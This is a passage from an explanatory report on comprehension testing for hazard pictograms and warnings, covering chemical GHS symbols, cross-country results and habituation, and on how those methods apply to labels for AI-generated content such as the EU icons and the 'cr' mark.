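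The Content Credentials mark, "cr", is closer to the biohazard symbol because its letters mean little to most people. Viewers have to learn that they can open it and that it isn't a warning, and some may mistake it for a copyright sign. C2PA and its member companies are the obvious ones to teach this, but they can't train everyone who looks at pictures the way a laboratory trains its staff.

The inverted black triangle on some medicines in the European Union gives a rough idea of how this might go. It means that regulators are monitoring the drug more closely than usual, often because it is new. *What are the patients' and health care professionals' understanding and behaviors* describes a survey in which 36% of 2,918 respondents correctly understood the triangle and its accompanying message. The figure was 48% among those who had seen the triangle before and 24% among those who had not.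 Seeing it may not have caused all of this difference, since health professionals see it more often and know more about drugs anyway. Even among pharmacists, who did best, only 45% were right.

Many people who misunderstood the triangle thought the drug was toxic or had more side effects than others, which is much the same mistake as taking "cr" for a warning.

None of these AI marks helps viewers much in deciding what to do next. The IAEA could design its symbol around running away because that is the right response to an exposed radioactive source, whoever finds it. No single response is right for all AI content. A student watching an accurate animation of a heart can carry on, while somebody about to share the riot photograph should find out where it came from. Lawmakers have mostly specified what a label must disclose and left viewers to work out how to respond.

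A notice such as "Check the source before sharing" would be closer to the IAEA's approach, and testers could use Gallup's question and ask people what they would do if they saw it. The notice would be a nuisance on most AI content, so it would suit only the high-risk posts for which Meta's 2024 policy allowed a more prominent label.

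## How is a symbol tested, and what counts as understood?

In a comprehension test, people who may one day depend on a symbol look at it and say what they think it means. The 1991 protocol from the International Institute for Information Design (IIID) describes the procedure for 40 redesigned American safety symbols and the 40 older versions they were meant to replace. The University of Cape Town's method for the GHS also covers whole labels and data sheets. The United Nations circulated that method as a draft in 2002, and it is now Annex 6 of the system.

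### From recruitment to score

Testers first recruit the people the symbol is meant for. The IIID protocol's sample includes industrial workers and a significant number of older people, who had more trouble with symbols in earlier studies. The Cape Town method excludes university students, because researchers had already relied heavily on them and they aren't typical of the workers and consumers who handle chemicals.

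In the IIID test, each person gets a booklet with one symbol per page, in a different order from everyone else's. One group sees the old designs and another sees the new ones, since 80 symbols would be too many for one sitting; an earlier test of 25 took about an hour.

Each page asks exactly what the symbol means and what to do about it, with a blank for each answer. The booklet begins with a sample symbol and a poor answer, which gives the meaning as "gears and hand" and the action as "be careful". This describes the drawing but doesn't show that the person understood it. A good answer explains that moving gears could injure you and that you should keep your hands away from the machine. Gallup's interviewers asked much the same second question about the new radiation symbol.

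In the Cape Town method, a panel that includes employers, employees and researchers then scores the answers. Before the study starts, the panel agrees on what belongs in each of five categories and tries the categories out on five or ten people. The sample answers in this table, for a skull and crossbones on a bottle, are invented.

| Category | Definition | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matches the intended meaning, or is close enough to act on safely | "Poison, don't drink it" |
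| Partly correct | Contains some of the meaning, but not enough to act on safely | "Something strong" |
| Incorrect | Wrong, or barely related | "Pirates" |
| Critical confusion | The opposite of the intended meaning, which may lead to a dangerous act | "It kills germs, so it makes water safe" |
| Can't answer | No meaning given | "I don't know" |

A symbol's test result can depend on which answers count as "correct" and which as only "partly correct". In the Turkish factory study, the skull sign fails badly if only "toxic material" counts as correct, but it scores 95.7% if the panel decides that "danger of death" is also enough to keep people safe.

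### Why open questions give lower scores

Multiple-choice tests are quicker to score, but people can guess. If a share $k$ of participants know the meaning and the rest pick at random from $m$ options, the expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a symbol that 40% of people understand would score 55% if everyone else guessed at random, and one that 80% understand would score 85%. Real participants usually do better than random guessers because they can rule out implausible options, and reading the right answer may remind them of the meaning. An open question is closer to real life, since someone looking at a drum of solvent has no list of possible meanings to choose from.

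A list of answers also reveals only the mistakes its writers thought of. The IAEA learned that children saw a propeller in the radiation trefoil, which few test designers would have offered as an option. This matters most for critical confusions, because the designer may not have thought of the most dangerous misreading.

### The pass mark and the size of the sample

The American standard ANSI Z535.3 requires at least 85% correct answers and no more than 5% critical confusions. The IIID protocol took both figures from the 1991 draft. The figure usually quoted for ISO's symbols is 67%, so a symbol that three-quarters of people understand would meet the ISO figure but fail the American one. Both organizations have since revised their standards, so these figures are worth checking against the current editions.

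A pass also means little if few people took the test. Suppose 43 of 50 participants answer correctly, which is 86%. A common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval, the Wilson method, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ the number of people and $z$ is 1.96. For 43 out of 50, the interval runs from about 74% to 93%. The symbol passed, but the true figure for the whole population could easily be below 85%. A symbol that only 80% of people understand would still have about a one in five chance of passing with 50 participants. For the whole interval to be above 85%, 48 of the 50 would have to be right.

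Critical confusions are even harder to rule out because they are rare. In a test with 50 people, a symbol passes with two critical confusions (4%) and fails with three (6%). A symbol that one person in ten would dangerously misread would still have about an 11% chance of passing. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, testers need 59 people with no critical confusions.

All of this assumes a random sample. If the participants are all office workers, testing more of them narrows the interval but doesn't show whether farm workers understand the symbol.

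### The Cape Town method

The Cape Town researchers' method has eleven modules and was meant to work for people with little schooling. Focus groups first check whether the questions, colours and rating scales make sense in the local culture. An interview then covers each person's background, work experience, eyesight and colour vision. Six modules deal with labels, symbols and data sheets. The rest are a simulation, a closing interview about training, and an exercise in which workers learn in groups of six to ten.

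Farm workers, other workers and consumers are each split into literate and non-literate groups, with at least 100 people per group for the larger modules and 50 for the others. Groups of managers, health professionals and inspectors need only 25 to 50 people. Two people independently translate the questions, two others translate them back into English, and the team aims for an error rate below 5% on the first attempt. Interviewers read the questions aloud.

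Participants see a complete label attached to a container, because people with little formal education rely more on context. The chemicals are invented but plausible, so nobody can answer from experience with the product. The IIID booklet shows each symbol alone on a page and tells people only where they might encounter it. This is a better test of the drawing itself, but the labelled container is a better test of how people will interpret the symbol in a storeroom.

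Besides asking what a symbol means, interviewers ask how dangerous the product would be to the participant and then to a spouse or child, and how the participant would use, store and dispose of it. In the simulation, observers watch people handle a chemical and note whether they read the label and put on protective equipment. The labels vary in the size of the skull and in whether they include the word "Danger".

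The time estimates for the individual modules add up to between five and eight hours per person, and people who can't read take longer. The method therefore allows testers to divide the modules among participants. It leaves out children, who need specialized methods, although a label on a household cleaner ought to protect them too.

### Do pictograms help when the words are already there?

*Comprehension of hazard communication* (Boelhouwer, Davis and colleagues, 2013) reports two American experiments on what pictograms add to written warnings. In the first, 88 students and 45 experts from professional safety societies answered questions about two chemicals. Each participant could consult the chemicals' safety data sheets, one with pictograms and one without.

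The students answered 67% of the questions correctly and the experts 86%. Pictograms for physical hazards, such as the flame, improved answers about those hazards for both chemicals. Pictograms for health hazards made no significant difference. The researchers suggest this is because a flame always means that something burns, while the torso with a star covers several harms. When the survey asked whether the chemical might cause genetic defects, only 26% of the answers were right, even though participants reported checking the sheet for 67% of those answers.

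In the second experiment, 55 engineering students, 21 workers and 52 experts each saw twelve labels, all with the word "Danger". Some could look at the label while answering, and others had to remember it.

| Group | Label in view | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 89% | 80% |
| Workers | 91% | Not tested |
| Experts | 92% | 81% |

Hazard pictograms significantly improved scores only for people answering from memory, so they may do more to help people remember a warning than to understand it. Pictures of protective equipment, such as gloves and goggles, did help people who could see the label.

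Hazard pictograms slightly lowered perceived danger, which surprised the researchers. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the chemicals at 5.2 with the pictograms and 5.4 without them. Pictures of protective equipment raised the rating from 5.1 to 5.4. These shifts are small, but they don't support the idea that adding a skull or a flame automatically makes people more cautious.

Students were the largest group in both experiments, a weakness the Cape Town method was meant to avoid. The label scores are also somewhat inflated, because participants got full marks on any question the label gave no guidance on. Every version included the full text, so the results don't show how well anyone would understand the pictograms alone.

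### What the EU has published about its icons

The EU's tests also found that icons worked better with words. According to an annex to the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, testers in several member states measured trust, how authentic people thought the content was, and whether they noticed, recognized and understood the icon. People noticed all the designs well, but versions with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* claims more broadly that performance "improved across all measures" when a text label accompanied the basic icon.

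The Code states that the findings and methodology will be public, but the Commission does not appear to have released them by early December 2026, four months after the labels became compulsory. The European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026), published to support the drafting, covers watermarks and similar techniques, not how people interpret an icon. Without a full report, outsiders cannot tell how many people took part, what questions they answered, whether the questions were open-ended, or what share got the meaning right.

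The missing scores matter because a design can be significantly better than another and still be poor. The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested waste-sorting labels on 11,096 people in eleven member states. Participants sorted 42.6% of items correctly with the new labels, compared with 32.7% without them. The labels clearly helped, but people still put more than half of the items in the wrong place. Readers could not have known this if the Centre had reported only that performance improved. The Commission evidently knows how to run and publish such tests, since it has also published the final report on a label for product guarantees. That report, London Economics' *Design and behavioural research study to create an EU harmonised label* (2025), describes an experiment on whether people understood and recognized the designs.

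"Trust" is an awkward measure for an AI label. According to the Code, the label is meant to inform people of the content's artificial origin, not how trustworthy the content is. If an icon made people trust an accurate picture less, it's unclear whether that should count for or against the design. The summary in the Code doesn't specify whether the testers meant trust in the icon or in the content.

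The Code also asks companies to consider children, elderly people and people with limited language or digital skills when designing labels. The published summary gives no results for these groups. Under the Cape Town approach, each group would need its own sample, because a good average can hide a group in which most people don't understand the label.

### Tests of other AI labels

Gamage and colleagues (2025) compared ten designs for AI labels on social media that varied in tone, colour, icons, position and level of detail. According to the summary in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 2025), every design led participants to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but their trust in the label depended on the design. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) adds that a label's wording, placement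 and visual form changed what people took it to mean.

By the standard of a chemical symbol test, the labels made a good start because they conveyed the minimum, that AI was involved. But an answer that AI "generated or edited" a picture could describe anything from an invented riot to a brightened sky, so a strict panel might score it as only partly correct. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, likewise argues that a generic "AI-generated" label can lead people to misunderstand how the content was made.

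Small changes in wording also affect what people infer about motives. In earlier research that Höltervennhoff and colleagues review, participants correctly connected "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. The EU's law uses "manipulated" for content that AI has changed, but the icon uses "modified", which probably avoids some unintended accusations of deceit.

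A more detailed label isn't necessarily clearer, because the people who fill it in have to understand it too. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested a system in which creators credit AI the way a film credits its crew. They list the techniques they used and why, and mark the parts of the picture that AI changed. Fifteen creators each uploaded three images about a conflict between the United States and Iran, with notes on how each was made.

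They described the same images in very different ways. For an entirely AI-generated image of an airstrike, nine chose "scene simulation", two "scene extension", two "visual enhancement", one "public-figure simulation" and one "audio cleanup", although the image had no sound. Only six marked nearly the whole image as AI-made, and six marked nothing. A viewer who fully understood the label "visual enhancement" could still be misled about the image. Chemical suppliers can also misclassify products, but they have written criteria to check against.

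Fifteen other people tried the system as viewers. Twelve said they understood how AI had been used, and fourteen said the information helped them decide how much to trust an image. The viewers were judging their own understanding, which nobody scored. Creators and viewers both rated their AI literacy as high, but before the test only four creators and five viewers recognized that a satellite image was AI-generated.

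Research on chemicals gives another reason to be wary of self-assessment. Boelhouwer and colleagues cite a British study of electroplating workers in which 92% of experts thought safety data sheets were too complex for the workers, but only 32% of the workers agreed. The study also found that the workers did not fully understand the long-term effects of the chemicals they used every day.

### What would count as a critical confusion?

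For an AI label, a critical confusion would be a misreading that leads someone to reject something true and important, or to rely on something false. Under the Code, the label is about origin, so a test based on the Code would mark "this is false" as a wrong answer for any content. Whether the mistake is dangerous depends on the content. Someone who reads "AI generated" as "false" will happen to be right about the invented riot photograph. The same reading could lead a person to ignore the warning in a flood agency's generated picture of the streets that will soon be under water.

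People do seem inclined to read the label this way. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports several experiments in which people judged identical text less accurate when it carried an AI label. LeeYouk cites work by Altay and Gilardi that links this scepticism to an assumption that AI wrote the whole text. But a reader may understand the label and reasonably expect AI to make more mistakes, so a lower rating doesn't prove that they misread it. Only an open question, such as "What does this label tell you about whether the story is true?", would distinguish that reader from one who misread the label.

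The opposite mistake is to take a missing label as a sign that somebody has checked the content. Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on only 14 of 43 deepfakes they collected by searching for sensitive topics, so a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is real. The table shows how testers might score four cases.

| What people see | Correct reading | Critical confusion | Possible harm |
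|---|---|---|---|
| "AI generated" on an accurate picture of a coming flood | AI made the picture, which doesn't settle whether the warning is true | "The warning is fake" | Staying in a dangerous place |
| No label on the invented riot | Nobody has disclosed AI use, but AI may still have made it | "The platform has verified this" | Spreading a false report |
| "AI modified" on a photograph with a swapped face | AI changed something that may matter | "They only fixed the lighting" | Believing the wrong person was there |
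| "cr" on a genuine news photograph | A record of the file's history is available | "AI made this" | Dismissing real evidence |

A test can catch these mistakes only if it mixes true and false content, with and without labels. Many existing experiments can't catch them, because all their material has the same origin and no label contradicts the item it is on. The experiment that Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan designed in *Implied Authenticity Effect* comes closer, because it also measures how authentic people find unlabelled images after they have seen labelled ones.

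Testers should also show the marks as people normally encounter them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 31 posts with a visible sign of AI in the picture itself, and in 14 of them the only sign was a small Gemini symbol in the bottom right corner. A label that tests well when it fills a survey screen may do much worse at that size in a feed people scroll through quickly.

The 5% limit on critical confusions could be a starting point, but it would be too high for some posts. The deepfakes in the same audit had a median of 160,000 views, and if 5% of those views involved a critical confusion, a single post would produce 8,000. That might not matter for a picture of a furnished flat, but it would for a forged evacuation order, so testers could set a stricter limit for labels on posts about emergencies and elections.

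## Do symbols and labels mean the same thing in different countries?

GHS pictograms look the same in Malaysia and Thailand, but people in the two countries have scored very differently on tests of what they mean. Ta, Mokhtar and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of the Comprehensibility of Chemical Hazard Communication Tools*, interviewed 150 managers, supervisors and workers at 25 Malaysian companies. Seven of the nine pictograms reached 67% correct, the threshold usually quoted for ISO's symbols. Roonnaphai, Na Chiangmai and Bunchuailua (2025), in *Comprehension of labels of hazardous chemical household products among consumers*, surveyed 310 Bangkok residents, and only four pictograms reached that threshold.

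Studies from other countries help explain the gap. *Chemical Hazard Communication Comprehensibility in South Africa* (London, Dalvie and Rother, 2012) reports on a 2003 survey of consumers and of workers in industry, transport and agriculture. Sathar (2015) gives the number of participants as 402 in *Demographic determinants of chemical safety information recall in workers and consumers*. For *An Analysis of the Comprehension of Pictograms*, Po (2008) tested mostly people in the chemical industry in the Philippines. For *Factors Affecting Comprehensibility of the Globally Harmonized System of Chemicals*, Miller (2020) recruited 422 Americans online who had worked with chemicals and had safety training. In the newest study of workers, *Assessment of the State of Knowledge of Chemical Safety*, Hormozi, Laal and colleagues (2025) tested 80 people at two companies in Zahedan, Iran.

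| Country and study | Participants | Question format | Best understood | Worst understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, London and colleagues | 402 workers and consumers | Interview; partly correct answers counted | Skull 98%, flame 93% | Corrosion and gas cylinder, with critical confusions of 5% or more |
| Philippines, Po | Mostly chemical industry staff | Symbols with varying amounts of text | Skull and flame | Gas cylinder, flame over circle, corrosion |
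| Malaysia, Ta and colleagues | 150 company staff | Interview with open questions | Flame 99.3%, skull 94.7% | Gas cylinder 27.3%, flame over circle 28.0% |
| United States, Miller | 422 trained users of chemicals | Online questionnaire | 71% correct over the whole survey, not split by pictogram | Not split by pictogram |
| Thailand, Roonnaphai and colleagues | 310 Bangkok residents | Matching pictograms to meanings | Environment 86.8%, flame 79.7% | Exclamation mark 15.5%, health hazard 27.4% |
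| Iran, Hormozi and colleagues | 80 workers | Multiple choice, with some symbols from older systems | Explosive 100%, flammable 96.3% | Corrosive 37.5% |

### Which pictograms do people understand best?

The flame and skull symbols rank high almost everywhere. They took the top two places in South Africa, the Philippines and Malaysia, and in Bangkok they came just behind the dead fish and tree symbol.

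They also do better than the health hazard torso and the exclamation mark, but the gap varies a great deal. In Malaysia, 76.0% of participants understood the torso and 73.3% the exclamation mark, about 20 points fewer than the skull. In Bangkok, the torso was almost 50 points behind the skull, and the exclamation mark was 60 points behind. Matching the nine pictograms to nine meanings at random would get each one right 11% of the time, so Bangkok's 15.5% for the exclamation mark is little better than chance. A better drawing may not fix this, because the mark covers five kinds of harm listed in *'Read this and be safe!'*, from skin allergy to milder poisoning.

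A realistic drawing isn't enough either. The gas cylinder pictogram shows the container but not how it could be dangerous, and only about a third of people in Bangkok and fewer in Malaysia knew what it meant. The flame over a circle looks like the ordinary flame, so almost half of the Malaysian participants thought the two meant the same. Ta and colleagues note similar confusion in Japan. Someone who makes this mistake will keep an oxidizer away from sparks but may store it next to solvents, where it could feed a fire.

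People who know what a pictogram means don't always know what to do about the hazard. Roonnaphai and colleagues also asked people to choose the right precaution for each pictogram. For the skull, 75.5% matched the meaning but only 31.9% picked "do not inhale vapors". Some of the others may have been thinking of poisons that people swallow. For corrosion, 54.2% knew the meaning but 77.4% chose protective gloves, probably because the picture shows a damaged hand.

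### Why the scores differ

Part of the gap between the Malaysian and Bangkok scores may come from differences in which answers counted as correct. Ta and colleagues describe the exclamation mark as meaning "harmful" and the torso as meaning "health hazards". In Bangkok, people had to match the exclamation mark to irritation of the skin, eyes or airways, and the torso to cancer or reproductive harm. A participant who thought "bad for your health" could have earned a point in Malaysia and none in Bangkok. This kind of mismatch is less likely for the flame, and its scores were much closer, at 99.3% and 79.7%.

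The South African survey shows how much scoring alone can change a result. The flame's 93% includes partly correct answers. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* (2016) reports the share of workers who gave fully correct answers: 81% for the skull, 61% for the flame and 54% for the exploding bomb, with none of the other nine symbols above 50%. The flame passes the strict American standard if partly correct answers count, but fails even the looser ISO standard if they don't.

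The question format probably doesn't explain why participants in Malaysia did better. People usually score higher when they can choose from a list, and only the Bangkok participants had one.

Occupation is a better explanation. Everyone in the Malaysian study worked for a company, and about a third were managers, who averaged 6.9 out of 9, compared with 5.8 for ordinary workers. Three-quarters of the Bangkok participants had jobs unrelated to hazardous household chemicals. A Zambian survey that Sathar describes found a similar divide within one country. The share of people who couldn't explain the symbols was 31% in industry, 63% in transport, 67% in agriculture and 85% among consumers. Sathar doubts that the survey's method, which had people rank labels by how dangerous they seemed, measures comprehension. Still, the 54-point gap between industry and consumers suggests that differences between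 countries' scores may reflect who was surveyed rather than nationality.

More education was associated with better understanding of the symbols in some studies but not in others. Malaysians with a degree averaged 7.2 out of 9, and those who had finished only secondary school averaged 5.6. In Zahedan, workers with a university education got 85% of the symbols right, compared with 70% for the rest. But the Bangkok participants did worse than the Malaysians, even though 71% of them had at least a bachelor's degree and only 41% of the Malaysians had a tertiary degree. A degree in an unrelated subject presumably doesn't teach people what the symbols mean. Miller found no significant effect of education in the United States, but 83% of that sample had been to college, so there was little variation to measure.

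The evidence for training is stronger, because some of it comes from experiments. In a 2003 American experiment that the 2016 review describes, researchers taught people symbols such as the biohazard sign and then tested them. Participants aged 18 to 35 got 88% right and those aged 50 to 67 got 68%, both far above their scores before training. When the same researcher ran a similar experiment in 2008, both age groups again improved, but reached only a little over 40%. Trained participants also did better in the Philippines.

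It is less certain that on-the-job training helps. Of the Zahedan workers, 98.8% had received some, yet only 37.5% recognized the corrosive symbol and about 32% had never seen the torso symbol on a container. Miller found that training made no significant difference to pictogram scores, but everyone in her survey had been trained, so she couldn't compare them with untrained people. More years of work and frequent contact with chemicals predicted higher scores, but all the factors she measured together explained only about 15% of the variation.

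Malaysian workers had another advantage: their country already required similar danger symbols, with the hazard written in the middle in English and Malay. For years, people had in effect learned what each picture meant from the label itself. Participants who knew about those rules averaged 6.6 out of 9, and the others 5.6.

The effect of culture is the hardest to isolate. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* describes a study of 115 farm workers in South Africa's Western Cape, who looked at ten pictograms used on pesticides. "Wear gloves" was the only one that more than half of them understood. The workers drew on their own surroundings to interpret the rest. Men did better than women on nine of the ten, but this may reflect training rather than culture, because few of the women had received pesticide training. In Ghana, 31 workers from a marketplace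 near Accra saw six symbols common in the United States. The skull was understood by 81% of them, the prohibition sign by 58%, and each of the other four by less than half.

None of the studies in the table gave the same test to matched groups in two countries. The IAEA's trials of its new radiation symbol came closer, because Gallup showed the same designs to people in eleven countries. Results for the winning design varied little from country to country. Culture may well matter less than the differences between national scores suggest, at least for pictures of death and fire.

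### What people in five countries call AI content

Most AI labels consist of words, so translation affects them more than it affects a flame pictogram. The widest comparison across countries is a 2023 working paper by Epstein and three co-authors, which Eastwood summarizes in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* It dates from before platforms had labelled much content. The researchers surveyed more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China, in four languages. They randomly assigned each participant one of nine terms, then asked whether it applied to each of 20 types of content described in writing.

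People across the five countries associated "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" with AI, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content. "Synthetic", "edited" and "not real" fitted neither group well. Age, education and familiarity with AI made little difference, which is encouraging after the chemical results.

English, Spanish and Portuguese speakers associated "artificial" with automation, but Chinese speakers associated it with human involvement. The usual Chinese word, *rengong*, can mean "artificial" or "done by people", and a company's *rengong* customer service is staffed by people. *Rengong* is also the first half of the Chinese term for artificial intelligence, where the second half makes the meaning clear. If a label shortened the term to "artificial", some readers could therefore think it meant that people were involved.

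Translating the text back into English, as the Cape Town method requires, might not catch this problem, because *rengong* correctly comes back as "artificial". Testers would have to ask Chinese readers who they thought made the picture, based on the label.

The survey is early and limited. Participants judged written descriptions instead of posts in a feed, and they saw terms but no icons. Eastwood's comparison of "artificial" covers English, Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, so the Indian participants presumably answered in English, which most Indians don't speak. Three years of chatbots and AI videos may also have changed what people think the words mean.

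### Can the letters "AI" be a world symbol?

The EU's first draft let each language use its own abbreviation, but the final icons made "AI" the default. Local abbreviations are easier for local readers. German speakers write KI, French and Spanish speakers IA, Poles SI, Hungarians MI and Turks YZ. But videos cross borders, and somebody in Madrid can't be expected to know that a Hungarian "MI" in the corner means AI made the picture. Czech uses UI, which software developers everywhere read as "user interface". A single abbreviation avoids this confusion, and many people who say KI or IA will know "AI" from the news and product names.

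It's less clear what happens where people use another alphabet. China's standard accepts "AI" on its own for that part of the label, so its regulators evidently expect people to recognize it. But to someone who reads only Bengali or Amharic, the letters have no sound or meaning, so they would have to be learned, as the biohazard symbol is.

People can learn the letters "AI" as a shape, but the shape has to stay the same, and the EU lets deployers choose the typeface. In many typefaces a capital I looks exactly like a lowercase L, so "AI" can be mistaken for the name Al. A fluent reader of English can tell which is meant from context, but someone who knows only the shape can't. The letters also lack the uniqueness Baldwin wanted for his symbol, because advertisements for phones and washing machines already use them as a selling point.

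The letters "AI" could still be the common part of a label if local words stood next to them. Po found that adding at least some text to the GHS pictograms raised the overall comprehension score by 163%. The EU's own tests also favoured icons with words. For a Bengali audience, the sensible label would be "AI" followed by "made by computer" in Bengali. However, this solution depends on people being able to read.

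### People who can't read or see the label

Chemical labels have pictures, such as a skull or a flame, for people who can't read, while the EU's icons use only letters and words. Adding a picture might help, but the 2016 review includes an American experiment in which symbols on medicine leaflets did not improve recall among adults from basic education programmes, possibly because they didn't understand the symbols. For a video, a short spoken notice seems more promising, since anyone who can follow the soundtrack could follow the notice.

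It would also help blind people, for whom most AI labels don't work. In *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 blind or low-vision people and 15 sighted people, then had them look for signs of AI in posts on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Both groups often overlooked the platforms' labels and relied more on titles, descriptions and comments. Blind participants had fewer alternatives and depended mainly on what they could hear and on their existing assistive tools, such as screen readers, which read text aloud.

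A screen reader can't normally read text that is part of an image. A label on the content itself, which the EU prefers, helps sighted viewers but not blind ones unless the platform repeats the label as text. The "cr" mark has the same drawback. Ide and colleagues cite earlier research in which warnings about misinformation on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok didn't work for 72.4% of visually impaired users. Repeating the label in the post's title or description would take very little effort. The machine-readable mark could also help if phones were set up to detect it and announce it aloud.

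Audio-only recordings need a notice that everyone can hear. EU deployers may give it in English even if the recording is in another language. This is convenient for companies, but a listener who knows only Bulgarian won't understand it. China's alternative, a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code, is the same in every language, but few listeners know Morse code, and those who do will hear two Latin letters. Everyone else will hear a series of beeps that they could easily mistake for a phone notification.

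### Who has not taken part

The people who most need pictograms are largely missing from the chemical studies. The Bangkok survey admitted only people who could read and write Thai, and the American survey included only people who answered online surveys. Only five of the 150 Malaysian participants had not finished secondary school. In the South African survey, only 67 of the 402 participants worked in agriculture, the sector where workers were least likely to have had any training.

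The research on AI labels has wider gaps. The five-country survey included no African or Arab country, and nobody answered in Hindi, Bengali, Arabic or Swahili. The EU tested its icons in its own member states, and the participants in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* came from the United States and the EU. Ide and colleagues spoke to 13 people with impaired sight, enough to find problems but not to measure how common they are. None of these studies reports separate results for children or for adults who can't read.

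Results from one population may not hold for another, even for the same content. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) had 56 South Africans and 33 people of other nationalities rate unlabelled news stories about South Africa, some true and some fakes written by AI. The South Africans were better at recognizing the true stories but worse at spotting the fakes. They judged by what they knew about the country, while the others paid more attention to grammar and structure. The groups were small, but people who find a story familiar may need a label more, and a test on foreigners wouldn't show that.

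## Why do people stop noticing warnings, and will it happen to AI labels?

People look at a symbol during a comprehension test because a tester has asked them to. In daily life, they may pass the same symbol hundreds of times while thinking about something else. The result is usually called "label fatigue", a term that covers three separate problems.

One reason warnings fail is habituation, a declining response to something that keeps appearing without consequence. A worker who walks past the same storeroom sign every morning stops noticing it, however accurate it is. Another reason is over-warning. If harmless products carry warnings as well as dangerous ones, even a shopper who reads every label can't tell which products to worry about. People may also notice and understand a warning but ignore it because earlier warnings proved false.

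A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. Repainting the storeroom sign might make the worker look again, but brighter labels wouldn't help the shopper. It can also be hard to tell which problem people have. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, describes a 2012 laboratory study in which 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download. Of those, 56% later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. These participants might have stopped seeing warnings, or they might have concluded that most were pointless.

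### How habituation works

Vance and colleagues explain habituation with a theory from 1970. When people first see something, they form a mental model of it. The next time, the brain automatically compares what they see with the model. It responds less and relies on the model if the two match, but attention returns if they don't. The model fades during a break, so people partly recover their response.

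Attention to a warning starts to decline very early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped dramatically on the second viewing and fell further after that. It fell much less with "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance.

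Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements at the same time each day for five days, to find out whether people recover from habituation overnight. Participants saw 260 images a day for three seconds each. Twenty warnings always looked the same. Another twenty rotated through four variations: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. Each warning appeared four times a day. The other images showed ordinary software, including some new pictures every day, so the researchers could separate habituation from tiredness.

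Participants looked less closely as the week went on. The average number of fixations, or brief pauses of the gaze on one spot, fell 19%, from 9.1 per viewing on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Participants regained an average of about 0.37 fixations overnight, too few to make up for the decline. The brain scans also showed some overnight recovery early in the week, but none statistically significant by the fifth day. Responses to the changing warnings declined more slowly but didn't recover any better overnight.

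People don't normally view 260 images a day in a scanner, so the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment. They built an app store and told 102 students that somebody else owned it. Every weekday the students had to install and rank three apps on their own Android phones. Before each download, a warning listed what the app could do. The students had been told to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and had passed a quiz on these rules. They saw just under five warnings a day, and about a third of the warnings listed something forbidden.

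| Warning design | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

No single warning did much damage. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that a student would refuse a risky app after seeing $n$ warnings of the fixed design were

$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times e^{-0.027n}$$

where the odds are the chance of refusing divided by the chance of installing. Each warning therefore cut the odds by less than 3%. But the starting odds were about 8 to 1, and the average student saw about 71 warnings, which brings the odds down to about 1.2 to 1, or a 54% chance of refusing. With the changing design, the exponent was only −0.012 per warning. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next risky app, though this estimate is imprecise.

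The students still seemed to think the risks were important. When the experiment ended, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, and their concern about the safe ones at 2.0. A new colour or animation also made a difference of 21 percentage points, even though it gives nobody a reason to believe a warning. But some students may have learned that installing an app that seemed risky had no bad consequences, since the researchers had made sure that all the apps were safe.

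### Safety signs and cigarette packets

There seems to be much less evidence of this kind for signs on walls and drums, perhaps because it's hard to track workers' attention for months. Vance and colleagues quote Wogalter, a specialist in warnings, who wrote in 2006 that people can habituate even to well-designed warnings and suggested changing a warning's appearance where feasible. This is rarely feasible for a hazard pictogram, because people recognize it by its consistent appearance from drum to drum. The 2007 radiation symbol mostly avoids habituation, since people should see it only when they take a machine apart.

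People may look at a sign and still not notice it. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026), a paper on why people miss AI edits in pictures, cites an experiment in which expert radiologists looked straight at an object that didn't belong in the image and failed to report it.

The evidence on cigarette packets is better. Someone who smokes twenty a day has about 7,300 occasions a year to see the warning. To keep the warnings fresh, the European Union requires manufacturers to rotate three sets of pictures, one each year.

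Researchers on the International Tobacco Control survey questioned smokers in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States every year from 2002 to 2006. They found that new text and picture warnings both lost some of their initial impact, but Canada's picture warnings kept their effect longer than Britain's text warnings. Canada's warnings were also larger, and both countries used several messages at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotation. A yearly change is also far less frequent than in the app-store experiment, where the warning changed every time.

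### Proposition 65

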